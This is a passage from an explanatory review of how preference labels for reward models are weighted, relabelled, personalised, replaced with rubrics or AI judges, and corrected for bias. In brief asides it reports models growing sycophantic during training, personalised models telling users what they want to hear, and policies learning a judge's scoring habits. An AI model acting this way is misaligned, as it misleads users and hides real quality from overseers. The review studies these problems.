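Repeating items costs money too, and a few repeats catch only the worst cases. With ten repeated pairs, an annotator who guesses has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight of her earlier answers, and one who typically repeats 80% of her choices has a 12% chance of matching six or fewer. Ten repeats would add about 15% to the work of Community Alignment's median annotator, who made 67 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks would be expensive and suggest starting with a small set of repeated items, but they don't know how small a useful set could be. Screening annotators at the hiring stage won't replace the checks, because demographics,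 politics, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the inconsistency in their study.

They propose combining the checks into a reliability score for each annotator and multiplying her part of the training loss by it:

loss = Σ reliabilityₐ · lossₐ

The score could be the average of the checks or the lowest of them. If an annotator repeats 95% of her choices but changes her choice half the time when the responses swap sides, she would score about 0.73 using the average and 0.5 using the lowest.

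These checks still miss annotators who consistently read a word such as "helpful" differently from the developer. Finding them takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

### Weighting annotators by agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a related method that does have test results, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It needs no repeated items, but each pair must be labeled by several people.

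RGPO adapts Dawid and Skene's 1979 procedure for estimating observers' error rates. It assumes that each pair has a true answer, which is A, B or a tie. It starts with a guess at those answers and estimates how often each annotator reports them correctly. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to annotators with higher estimated accuracy, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. RGPO excludes pairs that come out as ties from training.

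The remaining pairs get a weight that depends on how strongly reliable annotators agree:

weight = ½ · (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 when the annotators who chose a side are unanimous and 0 when their reliability-weighted votes split evenly, and λ controls how sharply the weight rises with s. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51, so a contested pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

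Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref with DPO. The table gives its win rates on two benchmarks that use a language model as judge.

| Treatment of the labels | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, equal weights | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Weights only | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Equal votes, least confident labels removed | 45.2% | 36.1% |
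| Inferred answers only | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Inferred answers and weights | 46.6% | 38.3% |

The weights alone had almost no effect. Most of the gain came from the inferred answers, 29% of which were ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. RGPO may therefore help largely by discarding contested pairs. A much simpler filter, based on annotators' stated confidence, produced about half of the improvement on Arena-Hard.

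In other combinations of model, data and training method, most gains were similarly modest and a few scores fell slightly. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had produced very poor results with HelpSteer2 data. RGPO raised that Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it scored before any of this training.

RGPO also measures something different from what Ghafouri and colleagues want to measure. An annotator who always prefers short answers, working among people who prefer long ones, will get a low reliability score even if her taste is stable. If most annotators take the same shortcut, their scores will rise. Huang and colleagues say that the inferred answer isn't meant to impose a single correct view, but the training treats that answer as the correct one.

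### Relabelling an unwanted preference

Some preferences are stable and widely shared, but a developer still doesn't want to teach them to a model. Arena's voters disliked refusals even when the request was toxic. Movva and colleagues used their feature-finding method to locate pairs in which one response refused and the other complied. They took up to 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data.

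On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose 37 percentage points, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original labels had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error. The improvement is large for a repair that needed no new annotators, but the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The test also covered only the reward model, not a chatbot trained on its scores.

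A developer could also remove the pairs, which leaves the reward model with less evidence about refusals. Swapping the labels teaches it the opposite of what the voters chose, so someone has to decide that the voters were wrong. That decision is easy to defend for the pairs at the top of the list, where one model correctly refused a toxic request. Further down, a refusal may have lost because the request was harmless, and swapping that label would teach needless refusal. Whether to correct a preference also depends on the product. Arena's voters marked down responses that avoided sexual descriptions. The developer of a homework assistant would want to correct that preference, but the developer of a tool for adult fiction might not.

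Companies already make such decisions when they write annotators' instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. People who relabel data make them afterwards, without the annotators' knowledge, and the altered labels look like any others. It is therefore reasonable to expect anyone who releases a relabelled dataset to say which feature they used and how many labels they changed.

The choice also affects which models rank highest. When Movva and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena's ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Arena's scale, a 112-point gain raises a model's win rate against an evenly matched rival from 50% to about 66%. Counting the votes this way favors companies with cautious models over companies with permissive ones.

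### Fitting the model to a person or a group

If people have different tastes, no relabelling will suit them all, but a developer can fit a reward model to each person. Movva and colleagues tried this with the most divisive feature in the Community Alignment dataset, the use of paragraphs instead of lists. They estimated the average effect of each feature from annotators who had made few comparisons. For each annotator who had made more, they used between one and 16 conversations to adjust the effect of this feature. When they had little data on an annotator, the estimate stayed close to the average.

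With labels from 16 of an annotator's conversations, the adjusted model predicted that annotator's other choices up to 1.1% better in AUC. With fewer conversations, choosing pairs whose responses differed strongly in format worked better than choosing pairs at random. The gain in AUC is small, as expected from adjusting a single feature, and requires each user to label 16 conversations.

Fitting a model to each group spreads that burden across the group's members. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) modelled votes in 45 Reddit communities. They had a large model rewrite comments to vary attributes such as formality, humour and empathy, and trained small models to recognise 19 of these attributes. The preference model then learned how much each attribute counts in each community. For example, history enthusiasts rewarded long answers, and members of a forum about malicious compliance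 rewarded sarcasm. Li and colleagues report average accuracy 46.6% better than GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o had only a prompt, while their model trained on as many as 100,000 pairs per community, so the figure includes the benefit of training on votes as well as the benefit of distinguishing communities.

A model fitted to one person's choices may learn to tell that person what they want to hear. An annotator who tends to choose answers that match her politics, for example, would get more of them. Movva and colleagues therefore recommend personalising only low-risk features, such as format, and leaving political ones alone. This works for lists and paragraphs because they are named features that a developer can inspect. It is harder to judge whether tone is low-risk, because warmth can be a harmless matter of style or a way of avoiding an unwelcome correction.

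It also isn't obvious which choices express what someone wants. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who wants something relaxing to watch and might choose *Planet Earth* on an annotation form, although *Love Island* appeals more. They treat *Love Island* as the real preference. But a person might prefer an assistant that acts on the choice she would defend, and more data about her behaviour won't settle whether she does. Personalisation also assumes that people have stable tastes. If they reverse as many choices as the small three-day retest suggests, a developer may learn rather little from 16 conversations.

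### Rubrics for errors that readers miss

None of these remedies helps when annotators overlook an error. A rubric replaces the overall choice with a list of narrower questions, so that a grader has to look for particular facts. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), training on rubrics works as follows:

1. A strong language model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, on average seven or eight.
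2. It marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt.
4. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, grades each response using the rubric.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that beat their group's average more probable.

In one version, the judge checks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

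r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man should receive in the first four hours to correct severe acidosis. In the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

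Suppose response A does the calculation, cites the patient's blood values and recommends giving all 780 mEq. Response B, without explanation, recommends giving about 150 mEq and testing his blood again. The table grades both on a condensed version of the published rubric, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
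| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 before noting the lower dose | 0.7 | Unclear | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. B scores 1.0/5.3 = 0.19. A shows the steps but never mentions a lower dose, so a strict grader would give it 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 and a lenient one 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. Either way, the detailed response with five times the recommended dose scores higher than the terse one with the correct dose. The grader has to notice the error when using the rubric, but A's points on other criteria outweigh it in the weighted sum. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward to any response that fails an essential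 safety criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. To compare sources of reward, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria.

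| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| The response and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the best improvement, so much of the benefit comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics, which suggests that developers can save experts' time on writing criteria, though someone still has to supply good reference answers. One generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

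In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench results, so part of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o mini tends to score highly. This is much less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, where the models trained on rubrics also improved. Their relative gain over models trained on plain 1–10 ratings was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond and up to 31% on HealthBench.

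Experts can still disagree when they use a rubric. Two doctors could reasonably differ over whether a response meets the fourth criterion, or over which criteria belong on the list. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether model judges scored practitioner-approved answers above deliberately altered versions, and a rubric helped judges of every size. The test measured how well a model detects those alterations, not how often two physicians would give the same grades. A developer can measure that agreement by having two experts grade the same responses and calculating κ for each criterion, which would also identify the criteria that need rewriting.

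### Rewards that a program can check

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. The policy answers a mathematics problem, the program compares its final answer with the known one, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. A wrong answer gets 0 even if its explanation is persuasive. Once someone has written the answer or the tests, checking another response takes almost no extra work.

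The reward covers only what the program checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a reward for the final answer does not measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. A model can make two mistakes that cancel out, reach the right number and get full reward. The survey describes rubrics that penalise such faulty steps, and work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

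Tests can also be too easy, like the two that Wen and colleagues used as a reward. A model can also become more sycophantic while it trains on checked answers, as OLMo 3 did. For a poem or a message of condolence, a program can check only features such as length.

### Letting a model do the labelling

Expert rubrics and careful human comparisons are expensive, so many developers use AI feedback, in which a language model compares or scores the responses. In the simplest version, developers show an existing model the pairs an annotator would have seen. Song also describes Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises responses according to written principles, and self-rewarding models, which judge their own outputs as they train.

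These judges have the length and position biases described earlier, and Song notes that they also prefer text from their own family of models. Developers can use a judge from another family, average the verdicts of several judges, or have the judges debate, though averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share.

AI feedback also depends on human labels, because most judge models have themselves had preference training. They can pass earlier annotators' preferences on to the new model, which matters most for people whose tastes differ from those annotators'. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, examined models' internal activity as they processed responses that PRISM participants had chosen or rejected. Chosen and rejected responses produced distinguishable patterns in a pretrained model, but the difference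 was much weaker or absent in the version with further training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models with this further training make poor judges for groups outside the mainstream.

Their comparison of judges gives this some support. Qwen 3 14B reproduced 71.2% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which came from GPT-4, but only 47.2% of those in HH-RLHF, which came from people. Guessing would give 50%. The low agreement on HH-RLHF may come partly from its two sets of instructions, since a judge that always favours the more helpful response will be wrong on many of the harmlessness comparisons.

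Galatolo and Beloucif fit a simple classifier to a model's internal activity on 500 human-labelled pairs, use it to label about 50,000 more, and train on the result. On HH-RLHF, the classifier was right 57–62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between people. Models trained this way consistently beat models trained on the 500 labels alone. But the training experiments used standard datasets and relied on a model to pick the winners, so they don't yet show that the method serves the groups it is meant for.

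### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A developer can also keep the model judge, measure its bias and subtract it. Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 70% of 10,000 pairs. The developer has people label another 500 pairs, on which the judge picks the longer response 72% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The judge's rate is 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pairs is 56%.

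Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = L(AI labels, large set) − [ L(AI labels, small set) − L(human labels, small set) ]

Each L is an average loss over the pairs in that set. If the responses in the small set came from a different model, the method reweights them to resemble those in the large set.

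The correction removes a bias that the human sample reveals, but adds the sampling error of that small sample. How much the AI labels help therefore depends on how often the judge disagrees with people. If they disagree on 16% of pairs in the example above, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 from the 500 human labels alone. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 2.4 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other on 27% of pairs, so even a good judge could disagree with people often enough that this simple correction gains little. Xia and colleagues prove that another of their methods estimates people's preferences more accurately than human labels alone, provided that the judge's preferences are close to people's.

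To simulate the judge's verdicts, the researchers took a dataset with known labels and reversed 40% of them at random. They then restored the true labels on a fifth of the pairs. When the task was to write positive film reviews, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels produced outputs that scored as more positive than the starting model's 83.9% of the time. This rose to 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with all the true labels.

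The correction clearly worked, but it was tested on randomly reversed labels. A real judge's errors are harder to correct because they tend to favour particular features, such as length. The "human" labels for this task came from GPT-4o mini, not people. The comparison also left out a model trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels, so it doesn't show how much the AI labels contributed.

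A human sample can't correct mistakes that people share with the judge. If both miss the same false claim, the measured bias is zero. To correct such errors, a developer needs a small sample of carefully checked answers, which cost far more per label than quick comparisons.

### What human labels are still used for

Song describes a general move from human to automated judges, to save money and reduce variability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference data may matter less as verifiable rewards and AI-written training data spread, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. In all three, the aim is partly to find out what people accept or want, and no program contains that answer in advance.

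People also contribute judgements in forms other than a choice between two responses. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and the correction of AI feedback starts from a sample of human judgements. Visitors to Arena vote on finished models, and their votes influence what companies build next even if the companies never train on them.

It is much harder to tell how much any particular commercial model still depends on preference labels. In its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI doesn't say how much users' votes counted, and even developers of open models don't fully disclose their preference data and how they collected it. A company that credits "human feedback" could mean new comparisons by paid experts, thumbs-up votes, or a judge model trained on labels collected years earlier for another model. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many labels the company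 used, who gave them, which model wrote the responses, and at which stage of training the company used the labels.
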